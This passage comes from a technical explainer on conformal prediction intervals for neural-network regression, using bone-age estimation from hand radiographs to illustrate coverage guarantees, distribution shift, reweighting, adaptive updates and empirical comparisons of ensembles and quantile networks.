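2. Her error is no larger than q exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of the 100. If it is below the 90th smallest calibration error, at most 89 errors are smaller than hers. If it is above, at least 90 are smaller.
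3. Her error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 positions in the sorted list.
4. The probability that it holds one of the first 90 positions is therefore 90/100.

Only the third step uses exchangeability, the assumption that calibration and test cases could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. The hospital fixed the model before looking at any of the 100 cases, so it computes every error in the same way, and exchangeable cases give exchangeable errors. If the girl came from a clinic where the model predicts poorly, her error would tend to fall near the top of the list, and the third step would fail.

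The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy or the shape of its errors. A program that predicted "100 months" for every child would still reach 90% coverage, but q would be very large. Exchangeability is weaker than the usual assumption that cases are independent draws from one distribution. It holds, for example, when a hospital shuffles a fixed archive of radiographs and splits it into calibration and test sets.

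Two common shortcuts invalidate the third step even when the patients are exchangeable. The first is to compute errors on radiographs that the network trained on. Those errors will usually be too small, so a new child's error will rank near the top too often. The second is to compare two models on the calibration set, keep the one with the smaller errors and reuse those errors to set q. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this also loses the guarantee. The hospital should choose the model on separate data.

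Without ties, coverage can exceed the nominal level by at most 1/(n + 1), which is one percentage point for 99 cases. When the hospital rounds both estimates and readings to whole months, many errors will be equal, and coverage can exceed the nominal level by more than this.

### Scores that let the width vary

An interval of ±16 months for every child is too wide for the easy radiographs and too narrow for the hard ones. The proof still works if we replace the absolute error with another number, called a score, that measures how badly a value fits the model's output. The hospital must choose the formula for the score before calibration. The new interval consists of all values whose score is at most q.

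One choice is to divide the error by a predicted spread, s(x), which makes the interval ŷ ± q · s(x). The ensemble from the previous section could supply the spread. Its standard deviation was 8.6 months for the girl and 15.5 months for the second child, on whom its members disagreed. If the 90th smallest ratio in the calibration set is 1.9, then q is 1.9. This is larger than the bell-curve multiplier of 1.645 it replaces, so the ensemble was overconfident. The girl's interval becomes 104 to 136 months and the second child's becomes 91 to 149 months.

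The spread can also come from a second network that learns to predict the size of the first one's errors, but this can go wrong with few training cases. Kato and colleagues tested synthetic datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases and found that normalised intervals from a neural network sometimes became suddenly much wider on the smaller datasets. A likely cause is that a predicted spread close to zero produces a huge ratio, and a few such ratios are enough to raise q, which widens every interval.

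Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) starts from a lower bound L and an upper bound U that a network has learned with the pinball loss. Its score is

max(L − y, y − U)

which is the distance from the true value to the nearer bound, counted as positive outside the band and negative inside it. Take a child whose band is [107, 135]. A true bone age of 140 months scores 5, and one of 110 months scores −3. If the 90th smallest score in the calibration set is 3, CQR moves both bounds of every band outwards by 3 months, and [107, 135] becomes [104, 138]. If the network's bands were too wide to begin with, q is negative and every band shrinks.

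Because CQR adds the same amount everywhere, it doesn't always fix crossed quantiles. With a correction of 3, the crossed interval "125 to 118 months" becomes "122 to 121 months", which still contains no values. The guarantee still holds because misses on such cases count towards q, but other children get slightly wider intervals as a result.

Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2020), in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, prevent crossing with a small change to the output layer that keeps the network's lower bound, median and upper bound in order. The conformal step then multiplies the distance from the median to each bound by the same factor. With outputs of 107, 120 and 135 and a factor of 1.2, the interval runs from 104.4 to 138, almost the same as with CQR. The two methods differ more for a child with a very narrow band. Outputs of 118, 120 and 122 become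 [117.6, 122.4] with the factor and [115, 125] with CQR.

All these methods guarantee the total share of misses, but nearly all the misses may fall on one side. A doctor who worries only about bone ages above a treatment threshold could ask for misses on each side at most 5% of the time. The hospital then sorts the errors above and below the estimate separately and takes the 95th smallest of 99 on each side instead of the 90th smallest absolute error.

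Kato and colleagues find that no score is best on every dataset. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (Tailor, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reports large differences between scores. On building energy data, 90% CQR intervals were on average 4.7 units wide, against 1.9 for constant-width intervals. On a large dataset of Facebook posts, 99% CQR intervals were 31 units wide, against 153 for constant-width intervals. Coverage was close to nominal in all four cases. The Facebook result is probably due to a few extreme outcomes, which widen the interval for every post when the width is constant.

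Conformal prediction is closely related to recalibration, which adjusts a network's predicted probabilities after training so that they match observed frequencies. *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Dheur, 2025) establishes a formal link between the two and shows that recalibration also has finite-sample coverage guarantees.

### Getting by without a separate calibration set

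Setting aside 99 of 300 radiographs leaves the model with about a third fewer cases to learn from, so it makes larger errors and needs wider intervals. The effect is small when the database has 12,000.

Full conformal prediction uses every labelled case for both training and calibration. To decide whether 130 months belongs in the girl's interval, the method adds her radiograph to the training set with the label "130 months", retrains the model and checks whether her error ranks among the smallest 90%. Repeating this for each possible bone age gives the interval. The guarantee holds because her case is used in training the same way as the others, provided training doesn't depend on the order of the cases. But trying every whole month from 0 to 228 would take 229 training runs for one child.

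Cross-validation takes less computation. In *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Neural Networks Using Cross Validation*, Khaki and Nettleton (2020) divide the data into, say, five parts and train five networks, each without one of the parts. Every case then has an error from a network that was not trained on it, and they pool these errors to set the interval's width. In simulations, intervals from five or ten parts were narrower than split conformal intervals, which had used half the data for calibration, and the difference was largest with few cases. However, coverage fell below the nominal 90% on some of the ten real datasets, and the method has no proof of coverage. The rank argument doesn't apply, because the errors come from several networks, each trained on different data, and a new case isn't treated quite like the old ones.

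Variants called CV+ and jackknife+ do have a proof. They combine each old case's error with the new case's prediction from the network trained without that old case. The proof guarantees a miss rate of at most roughly 2α, rather than α, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only about 80% coverage, although coverage in practice is usually much closer to 90%.

Tailor and colleagues use full conformal prediction but avoid the retraining. They train the network once on all the data, then use a linear approximation to estimate how its weights would change if the new case were added to the training set with a given label. Under this approximation, each signed error changes linearly with the label, so they can calculate the labels at which the ranking changes without trying labels one at a time.

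On a dataset of 308 yacht designs, the approximation's 90% intervals averaged 1.6 units wide and covered 87.4% of cases, while those from split conformal prediction averaged 2.6 units and covered 89.6%. On a dataset of 45,730 proteins, the approximation's intervals were also narrower, at 10.2 against 13.0, but they covered only 87.5% of cases, a shortfall well beyond chance variation for a dataset of that size. The approximation lacks the coverage guarantee, and a variant that restores it needs a calibration set, as split conformal prediction does. Split conformal prediction therefore looks like the better choice for a safety-relevant system with plenty of labelled data.

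### An average over patients

The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over all the children who might arrive. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals never contain the true value for patients under 25. The guarantee still holds if coverage among older patients is high enough to keep the overall average at 95%.

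This can happen with the basic method in the previous section's example, which has nine easy children for every difficult one. With a large calibration set, split conformal prediction would give every child an interval of about ±10 months. It would cover 96% of the easy group and 39% of the difficult one, for 90% overall.

If the hospital knows the groups in advance, it can calibrate each one separately, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument then applies within each group. In the example, easy children would get about ±8 months and difficult ones about ±33, with 90% coverage in both groups.

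Each group needs enough calibration cases of its own. A calibration set of 99 would contain only about ten difficult children. With ten cases, the rule picks the tenth smallest error, which is the largest, so one child would determine the interval for the whole group. The hospital must also define the groups without looking at the calibration errors.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every child

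A doctor would prefer a guarantee of 90% coverage among children whose radiographs exactly match that of the girl she is examining. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that no method can guarantee this for every data distribution unless its intervals are uninformative. The theorem applies to continuous inputs, where any exact input has zero probability. Radiographs come close to this because they have thousands of pixels.

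Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it by imagining a slightly different world. For any exact radiograph, we can pick any bone age, however absurd, such as 200 months for a girl who is plainly about 120. The second world is identical to the real one, except that one case in a million is this exact radiograph with a true bone age of 200 months. The exact image has zero probability of appearing in the real world, so anyone who has it in the second world has a bone age of 200 months. A method with the desired guarantee must therefore include 200 months in its interval for this image at least 90% of the time.

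But a dataset of 1,000 cases from the second world has at most a 0.1% chance of containing the planted radiograph, and without it the dataset looks exactly like data from the real world. The method must therefore also include 200 months at least 89.9% of the time in the real world. Making the planted case rarer brings this figure as close to 90% as one likes. The same argument works for any number of months, so the interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

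A program that ignored the radiograph would do as well if it returned an interval containing every number nine times in ten and an empty interval otherwise. Even if the real data are smooth and well behaved, a method that meets the guarantee for every distribution must give useless intervals on the easy distributions too.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker goal, that coverage must hold in every group that makes up at least a given share of patients, without anyone naming the groups. A hospital that wants 90% coverage in every group of at least 10% of patients can use the crude method of reporting 99% intervals. These miss one patient in a hundred, and even if all the misses fell in a single group of that size, the group would still have 90% coverage. For bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 8.5 months, the intervals would grow from ±14 to ±22 months. Barber and colleagues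 prove that no method can do essentially better while guaranteeing this coverage for all distributions.

Progress therefore requires either fewer groups or an extra assumption. Barber and colleagues show that a modified split method can guarantee coverage for a restricted class of groups, such as patients who are similar by some chosen measure. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control*, a 2025 paper that reviews such compromises, cites a method by Zhang and Candès that comes close to the stronger guarantee if the scores follow a mixture distribution.

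Although the theorem rules out a guarantee, CQR intervals will still have close to 90% coverage for each kind of radiograph if the quantile network has learned nearly the right bounds for each kind. The hospital can check coverage for each group, but it has no proof of coverage for an individual child.

### Luck in the calibration set

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. If many hospitals use the same model and draw patients from the same population, each with its own 99 calibration cases, the rank argument shows that their coverage averages 90%. A hospital that happens to draw easy calibration cases gets a q that is too small, and its coverage will stay below 90% for as long as it uses that q.

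Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how much coverage varies. A hospital's long-run coverage is the share of all children whose error is below its q. If one replaces each error by its percentile in the population, the 99 calibration errors become 99 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 90th smallest of them. That number follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.9 and a variance of

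α(1 − α)/(n + 2) = 0.09/101

The standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points. Nine in ten hospitals would have coverage between roughly 85% and 94%, and about 6% of hospitals would fall below 85%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation drops to 0.9 points. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) studies coverage measured on a finite test set, which varies even more. If a hospital calibrates on 99 cases and tests on the 200 radiographs of the RSNA set, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 points from the test sample alone, so a result of 85% would not show that anything had gone wrong.

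A hospital that wants more certainty can take a larger error from the sorted list. Using the 94th smallest of 99 instead of the 90th leaves about a 6% chance that its long-run coverage is below 90%. The average coverage rises to 94%, so the intervals are wider than most hospitals would have needed. Kivaranovic and colleagues instead propose training networks for several quantile levels and picking one that reaches 90% coverage on the held-out cases. With ten candidates and 1,000 held-out cases, the chance that true coverage is 85% or less is under 7%.

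Other conformal methods offer less protection against an unlucky draw of the data. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) noted that no comparable finite-sample results were known at the time for methods other than split conformal prediction. For full conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a reason: the average guarantee alone can't rule out training sets that lead to intervals that miss every future case. They construct a score for which, with large datasets, this happens for nearly 10% of training sets, while average coverage is still at least 90%. The score is deliberately contrived, and nobody would use it.

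### The order of the cases comes from the base model

The width formulas show why the common conformal methods correct the scale of the intervals but not how the cases rank by width.

| Score | Width after calibration | Order of cases by width |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 2q | None, all widths are equal |
| Error divided by spread s(x) | 2q · s(x) | The order of s(x) |
| CQR | U(x) − L(x) + 2q | The order of the learned bands |
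| Factor of Kivaranovic and colleagues | q · (U(x) − L(x)) | The order of the learned bands |

In each row, q is the same number for all patients. So if the hospital's radiologists can read one radiograph in ten, they will receive the same children's radiographs before and after calibration.

Calibration does matter for a fixed threshold, such as the earlier one of 36 months. A child with a predicted standard deviation of 10 months has a 90% interval 33 months wide before calibration. With the calibrated factor of 1.9, the interval is 38 months wide, so the child goes to a radiologist. Calibration changes how many children exceed the threshold, but their ranking still depends on the model's predicted standard deviation.

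If that spread is uninformative, conformal prediction can't improve it. Suppose all five members of an ensemble make the same mistake on children with a rare disorder, so they disagree little, and their variance outputs are also low. Large errors in the calibration set will raise q, widening everyone's interval until 90% of all children are covered. The children with the disorder will still have some of the narrowest intervals, so the software will answer their cases itself.

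Separate calibration by group is an exception, because each group has its own q. If the hospital knows about the disorder and has enough labelled cases, the affected children can move ahead of the others in the queue. Within the group, the order again depends entirely on the model. The guarantee applies to all new patients together, so once the hospital defers some of them, coverage among the patients left to the model can differ from 90%. A later section examines this.

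## What can be proved when the data change

Conformal coverage rests on exchangeability, which fails if the clinic starts to receive different patients. The 90% guarantee then lapses.

### Coverage can rise or fall

Coverage can rise or fall when the patients change. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, simulated outcomes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 + x, so cases with a larger input x are noisier. They calibrated a constant-width 90% interval on 500 cases with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coverage was 90.0% on test cases of the same kind and 94.6% on cases where x was mostly small, because the interval was wider than necessary for these less noisy cases. If the two populations were swapped, the interval would be too narrow and cover only about 84%.

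Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, found such a loss of coverage on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. When they resampled the test cases to favour certain inputs, the average coverage of split conformal intervals fell from 90.2% to 82.2%.

In the earlier example with nine easy children for every difficult one, split conformal intervals of about ±10 months covered 96% of the easy group and 39% of the difficult one. In a specialist clinic where half the children are difficult, the same intervals would cover about 67%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) say in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will be too high or too low.

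### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the mix of patients has changed, the hospital can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble its new patients. The weight is the density ratio,

w(x) = density of x among new patients / density of x among calibration patients

For the specialist clinic, the ratio is 50/10 = 5 for difficult children and 50/90 = 0.56 for easy ones. Tibshirani and colleagues use these weights as follows:

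1. Add up the weights of the n calibration cases and the new case. Call the total W.
2. Give each calibration error the share w(xᵢ)/W.
3. Give the remaining share, w(x)/W, to an imaginary infinite error that stands in for the new child's unknown one.
4. Sort the errors and add up their shares, starting with the smallest error. The first error at which the sum reaches 1 − α is q, and the interval is ŷ ± q as before.

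If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary split procedure. The proof is also similar, except that if we know the n + 1 errors but not which case each came from, the chance that a particular error belongs to the new child is proportional to the weight of the case it came from, instead of being the same for all.

The guarantee of at least 90% coverage holds if the relation between input and outcome is unchanged, every kind of new patient could also have appeared among the calibration patients, and the hospital knows the density ratio, at least up to a constant factor. In the wing-section data, using the true weights brought coverage back to 90.8%.

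With a large calibration set, the specialist clinic's intervals would grow from ±10 to about ±26 months. They would cover nearly all the easy children but only 80% of the difficult ones, for an average of 90%.

### When the interval becomes infinite

Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration cases, each with a weight of 1, and wants 90% intervals. If the new child's weight is also 1, q is the 90th smallest error. If it is 6, q is the 95th smallest, and if it is 11, q is the 99th, which is the largest. Above 11, the 99 real errors make up less than 90% of the total weight, because 99/(99 + 11) is exactly 0.9. The sum reaches 90% only at the imaginary error, so the interval is infinite.

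The hospital can treat an infinite interval as an abstention and send the radiograph to a radiologist. For example, 18- and 19-year-olds made up 0.1% of the RSNA challenge data, so at a clinic where they make up 2% of patients, their weight would be 20. A calibration set of 99 drawn from the RSNA population would probably contain none of them, so all their intervals would be infinite.

With 999 calibration cases the limit rises to about 111, so the same teenagers get finite intervals, even though the calibration set probably contains only one or two people of their age. The 90% coverage applies to the clinic as a whole, and coverage among the teenagers may be much lower. The weight measures only how much more common a kind of patient has become. A disorder that is equally rare in both populations has a weight of 1 and never triggers an abstention, however inaccurate the model's predictions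 are for patients who have it.

### Fewer effective cases

Unequal weights make q less reliable, because a few cases largely determine it. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 100 calibration children, 90 of them easy with a weight of 0.56 and 10 difficult with a weight of 5, the effective sample size is 36. The specialist clinic's coverage would therefore vary from one calibration sample to another about as much as if it had calibrated on 36 of its own patients. Tibshirani and colleagues checked the formula by running ordinary split conformal prediction, without shift, on a number of calibration cases equal to the effective sample size. The spread in coverage closely matched that of the weighted method.

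Two theorems from 2026 describe this effect more precisely. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) studies coverage for the one calibration set that a hospital has drawn. If the density ratio is known and never exceeds a known maximum, the theorem limits how far coverage can fall below the nominal level, except with a small, chosen probability. A hospital can use this limit by calibrating at a somewhat higher level than it needs.

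Pournaderi's main example is a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the new one, which gives it a weight of about 21. An older method keeps each calibration case with a probability proportional to its weight, so it would retain only about 48 of 1,000 cases. Pournaderi proves that the maximum weight matters much less than the average weight in the most heavily weighted fraction of the new population, where that fraction equals the permitted miss rate. For 95% intervals, the average weight in the top 5% is 5.2, so 1,000 cases give an effective sample size of about 190. The usual formula would give more than 800, which is too optimistic if the model's largest errors are concentrated in the subgroup. That is quite plausible for patients who were rare in its training data.

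Isaev, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration*, bound how far the widths of weighted CQR intervals, and their coverage at different inputs, can differ from those of ideal intervals whose endpoints are the true quantiles. They too assume a known, bounded ratio. They also assume that the quantile network is accurate on average and that outcomes are neither too concentrated nor too sparse around the true quantiles.

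They also show that, in a simple constructed problem, no way of choosing the threshold can make the coverage error shrink faster than one over the square root of the effective sample size. Weighted conformal prediction achieves this rate, so a better calibration rule could improve only the constant. But the constants in their general bound are large. For the specialist clinic with 1,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, the calibration term alone exceeds 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee of coverage there.

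### Estimating the weights

A hospital rarely knows the density ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs, which requires no outcomes. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the input's estimated weight is p/(1 − p). On the wing-section data, which have only five input variables, two classifiers both led to 91.0% coverage.

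One of them, a random forest, sometimes put the probability p that a case was new at exactly 1, which made the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99. The limit avoids numerical problems, but it also weakens the signal that a case has no counterpart in the calibration set, and a hospital would want that signal for deferral.

Radiographs have thousands of pixels, so the ratio is much harder to estimate than with five variables. If the hospital can assume that only the mix of ages, sexes and reasons for referral has changed, and that the distribution of images within each combination is the same as before, it can compute the weights from those three variables, which is easier.

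Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that wrong weights lower coverage by at most half the mean absolute error in the weights over the calibration population. If the specialist clinic assumes that half its patients are difficult and the true share is 60%, coverage can fall by at most 10 percentage points. The actual loss would be about 2 points, because the ±26-month intervals still cover 80% of the difficult group.

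### Bounding the loss when the shift is unknown

Barber and colleagues take a different approach. The hospital chooses weights in advance, for instance by giving recent cases more weight, and a theorem limits the coverage it can lose under any kind of change:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ)

Here R is the list of all n + 1 errors, Rⁱ is the same list with the new case and calibration case i swapped, and w̃ᵢ is case i's share of the total weight. The total-variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping them doesn't change the distribution of the list, so every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds. Weights estimated from the data don't have this guarantee, even when the cases are exchangeable.

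If the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 in total-variation distance with each new patient, and each case is weighted 1% less than the one after it, the loss of coverage is at most 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, such as a switch to a different atlas, the same weights limit the loss to 5 points once the hospital has added 300 newly labelled cases. Weights of this kind raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% on Australian electricity data, where the nominal level was 90%.

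The distances are hard to find. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a simpler bound for a single shift between two populations, where coverage falls by at most the total-variation distance between them. At the specialist clinic, the share of difficult children rises from 10% to 50%. If the radiographs show which group a child belongs to, the distance is 0.4, so coverage must be at least 50%, and it is actually 67%.

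The hospital would get a much better bound from the distance between the two distributions of errors. That distance is 0.23, which gives a lower bound of 67%, almost exactly the actual coverage. But the hospital can compute errors for its new patients only if radiologists have read their images, and in that case it could measure coverage directly. The hospital can estimate the distance between the two distributions of images without any readings, but that distance may be close to 1 after even a harmless change of scanner, which would make the bound useless. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate the total-variation distance without knowing the two densities.

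*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces it with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the shares of errors that fall below any given size. This distance is never larger than the one it replaces and is often much smaller, so the bounds are generally tighter. The distance still depends on the errors of the new cases.

### Outside the range of the training data

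Suppose that every labelled radiograph comes from a child aged 16 or younger, and the hospital receives a radiograph of a 19-year-old's hand. Two possible worlds could be identical for children up to 16, while radiologists read such a radiograph as 228 months in one and 200 months in the other. The labelled data follow the same distribution in both worlds, so the interval from any method that relies on them will include 200 months equally often in each. To reach 90% coverage in both worlds, the interval must include each of 200 and 228 months at least 90% of the time.

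The same argument applies to every other possible reading. If readings could lie anywhere from 0 to 228 months, the interval would have to be at least 0.9 × 228 = 205 months wide on average. If readings had no limits, the average width would be infinite. Unlabelled radiographs of 19-year-olds wouldn't help, because those can be the same in both worlds too.

The impossibility theorem in the previous section concerned coverage for each exact radiograph. Here a method can't even guarantee average coverage over all 19-year-olds. Barber and colleagues likewise note of their own bound that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if a new case comes from a distribution that is nothing like the training data. Isaev and colleagues use a milder form of the argument to prove their lower limit. They compare two possible worlds that differ at a single input that is rare in the calibration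 data. The rarer that input is, the more cases it takes to tell the two worlds apart.

Medical knowledge can rule out some of the possibilities. If the developer assumes that a 19-year-old's bones are at least as mature as a typical 16-year-old's, the interval could run from 192 to 228 months. Its coverage would then depend on that assumption, which the labelled data cannot test.

### When the relation itself changes

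Density-ratio weights depend only on the inputs. If the radiologists switch to a different atlas while the mix of patients stays the same, the ratio is 1 for every radiograph and the weighted interval equals the unweighted one. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8.5 months, the 90% interval is ±14 months, and a new atlas that adds 12 months to every reading reduces its coverage to 59%.

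Weights can help with one kind of change in the relation, called label shift, where the mix of outcomes changes but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) with a method for it. An atlas switch is not label shift, because a hand that now receives a reading of 132 months looks like one that used to receive 120.

For other changes the hospital needs new readings. If it recalibrates on 99 readings made under the new atlas, the guarantee holds again, even though the model is out of date, because these cases are exchangeable with later patients. The intervals would grow to about ±23 months, or stay near ±14 if the hospital first used separate new readings to correct the estimates by 12 months.

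*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea, though only for models that choose between categories. The method uses part of a small labelled set from the new population to train an audit model, which predicts where the old model will fail, and the rest for calibration. Overall coverage is guaranteed whatever the shift. One version also calibrates separately for the cases the audit model rates reliable and those it rates unreliable. Coverage in the truly unreliable group then depends on how well the audit model sorts the cases. If that group makes up 20% of cases and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, nominal coverage of 90% could fall to 79%.

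Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, allow both the inputs and their relation to the outcome to change. They bound the average loss of coverage at individual inputs by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Their method learns a map that makes new cases resemble calibration cases, computes the interval for the mapped case and maps that interval back.

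The theorem assumes that the score changes smoothly with the outcome and that the score's density is bounded. The theorem's general form also contains a constant that remains even when there is no shift. For absolute errors in months that follow the bell curve above, the theorem would allow a loss of about 11 percentage points between identical populations. The practical method relies on learning the map well, which requires outcomes as well as inputs.

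### Adjusting as outcomes arrive

When cases come one after another and their outcomes soon become known, the software can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working value αₜ and update it after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, and αₜ settles only when about one case in ten is a miss.

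The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary has chosen. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite, so the next case can't be a miss and αₜ rises again. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and the next case must be a miss. Since αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, the hits and misses must nearly balance over time. With a starting value of 0.1, the miss rate over T cases differs from 10% by at most

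(0.9 + γ)/(Tγ)

With a step size of γ = 0.005, this bound is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 cases to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of 10%. For the first 200 cases, the bound excludes no possible miss rate. A step size of 0.05 would reduce 18,100 to 1,900, but the interval widths would vary more from case to case. A program could also satisfy the guarantee with useless intervals, by alternating between infinite and empty ones in the right proportion.

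Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of price volatility for 12 stocks. They report that it performed well on all 12, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with fixed α failed. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods and does not require knowing the size of the shift in advance. The original update rule is still used, for example in the safety analysis of *When World Models Lie* (2026).

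Share prices provide an outcome every day, but a hospital learns whether an interval was right only if a radiologist reads the image. If the software answers a case to save the radiologist's time, there is no outcome with which to update αₜ. Updating only on the deferred cases would adjust the intervals to a different group of patients from those the software answers for. Even if a radiologist read every child's image, adapting αₜ to the 12-month atlas change with γ = 0.005 would take at least 60 children on average, and too many intervals would miss in the meantime.

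The guarantee is also a poor fit for a single irreversible decision. Suppose a surgeon uses the interval to time an operation that permanently stops growth in one leg. If the interval is wrong, the method widens the intervals of later patients until the long-run miss rate is back at 10%, but this doesn't help the child who had the operation at the wrong time.

### Networks and ensembles without calibration

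Interval-output networks and deep ensembles are consistent under certain conditions, meaning that their estimates approach the correct values as the training data grow. Theory provides no finite-sample guarantee for either method.

For quantile networks, Isaev and colleagues draw on proofs that the error of the learned bounds shrinks at a known rate if the true quantiles vary smoothly with the input and the network has a suitable size and structure. A network that learned the exact quantiles for every kind of radiograph would keep its 90% coverage without weights under any covariate shift within the range of its training data, because the correct interval for a given image is the same in both populations.

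Real networks have some error, which a shift can magnify. If no kind of patient has become more than five times as common, the average error of a bound can grow at most fivefold. In the specialist clinic, it would rise from 1 month to 5 if the bounds were perfect for easy children and 10 months off for difficult ones.

A mean-variance network, and therefore an ensemble of them, can approach the correct interval if the noise follows a bell curve and the networks are flexible enough to learn the true mean and variance. The proof by Jain and Bates described earlier concerns epistemic uncertainty and doesn't establish coverage.

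Consistency also doesn't help with the 19-year-old's hand, because more radiographs of younger children barely constrain what the networks predict at 19. An ensemble may well widen its interval there, but Young's result doesn't show that it will widen by the right amount.

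## Comparisons on randomly split data

Interval-output networks and deep ensembles have no theoretical coverage guarantee on a finite dataset, so researchers have to measure how well they perform. Most comparisons use a random split. The researcher shuffles one dataset, trains on most of the cases, tests on the rest, and repeats this with new shuffles to see how much the results depend on chance.

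Shuffling makes the cases exchangeable, so split conformal prediction must reach its nominal coverage on average, and a clear shortfall suggests a mistake in the code. The experiments are more informative about how far the other methods' coverage is from that level and how wide all the intervals are. They don't show how the methods would perform on next year's patients or those of another hospital. A random split can even make a model look better than it is. If some children have several radiographs in the archive, images of the same child may end up in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than predicting for a new child.

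### How far uncalibrated intervals stray

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, compared ensembles, interval-output networks, conformal prediction and Bayesian methods, which start from assumed probabilities for the model's parameters and update them with data. They used ten datasets of 135 to 52,397 cases, split each at random 50 times, and set a nominal level of 90%. All the networks were small, with one hidden layer of 64 units.

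They also tested dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that takes less computation. A single network makes 50 predictions for each case, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and the spread of these predictions gives the interval. The table shows the lowest and highest average coverage on any of the ten datasets, before and after conformal calibration.

| Method | Coverage before calibration | Coverage after calibration |
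|---|---|---|
| Quantile network | 80.7% to 99.7% | 89.9% to 90.4% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 88.4% to 99.5% | 89.3% to 90.9% |
| Dropout, spread only | 30.9% to 96.2% | 89.7% to 91.3% |
| Dropout with a variance output | 86.5% to 100% | 90.0% to 90.9% |

The dropout rows confirm that the spread of predictions alone makes a poor interval. On test scores of pupils in Tennessee, this interval covered 31% of cases, and adding a variance output raised coverage to 88%. The deep ensemble reached 90% coverage on nine of the ten datasets, but its intervals were often too wide. On simulated data about ship propulsion, it covered 99.5% of cases with intervals five times as wide as those of a plain network with conformal calibration. Its point predictions were also unusually poor on this dataset. The cause may be the ensemble's optional training on altered inputs, since the dropout network with a variance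 output was trained with the same loss and predicted well.

Only one calibrated method, a Bayesian method called a Gaussian process, missed 90% by a wide margin, covering 86% on the ship data. The conformal guarantee applies to it too, so the likely cause is a numerical problem on data with almost no noise. Dewolf and colleagues also calibrated on the training cases, the shortcut that breaks the proof, and coverage dropped sharply for some models.

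### What calibration does to width

Dewolf and colleagues rescaled every outcome to a standard deviation of 1 before training. Of the eight datasets with usable widths for the deep ensemble, calibration narrowed its intervals on three and widened them on five. The wider intervals did not always cover more cases. On concrete-strength data, the uncalibrated ensemble covered 92.8% of cases with an average width of 1.19, while the calibrated one covered 89.3% with an average width of 1.32. The uncalibrated ensemble also had higher coverage and narrower intervals on two other datasets.

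The reason is that calibration took half of the training cases. On simulated data from a robot arm, the ensemble then explained 70% of the variation in outcomes, down from 93%, and its intervals widened from 1.03 to 1.62. Half is more than calibration needs. When Dewolf and colleagues trained on 75% of the cases and calibrated on 25%, intervals became 7% narrower on average and coverage barely changed.

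The ensemble's intervals were about 100 times as wide as those of other methods, both before and after calibration, on two datasets with a few extreme outcomes, one about comments on Facebook posts and the other about responses to blogs. A mean-variance network has to predict very large variances to account for extreme outcomes. Calibrated quantile networks had average interval widths of 0.29 and 0.27 on the same datasets.

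Dewolf and colleagues suggest that a huge interval may be sensible for an outlier, because the model has almost no information about it. A few huge intervals would do little harm in a system with deferral, since a person would handle those cases. But we can't tell from the average width whether only a few intervals are huge or most of them are.

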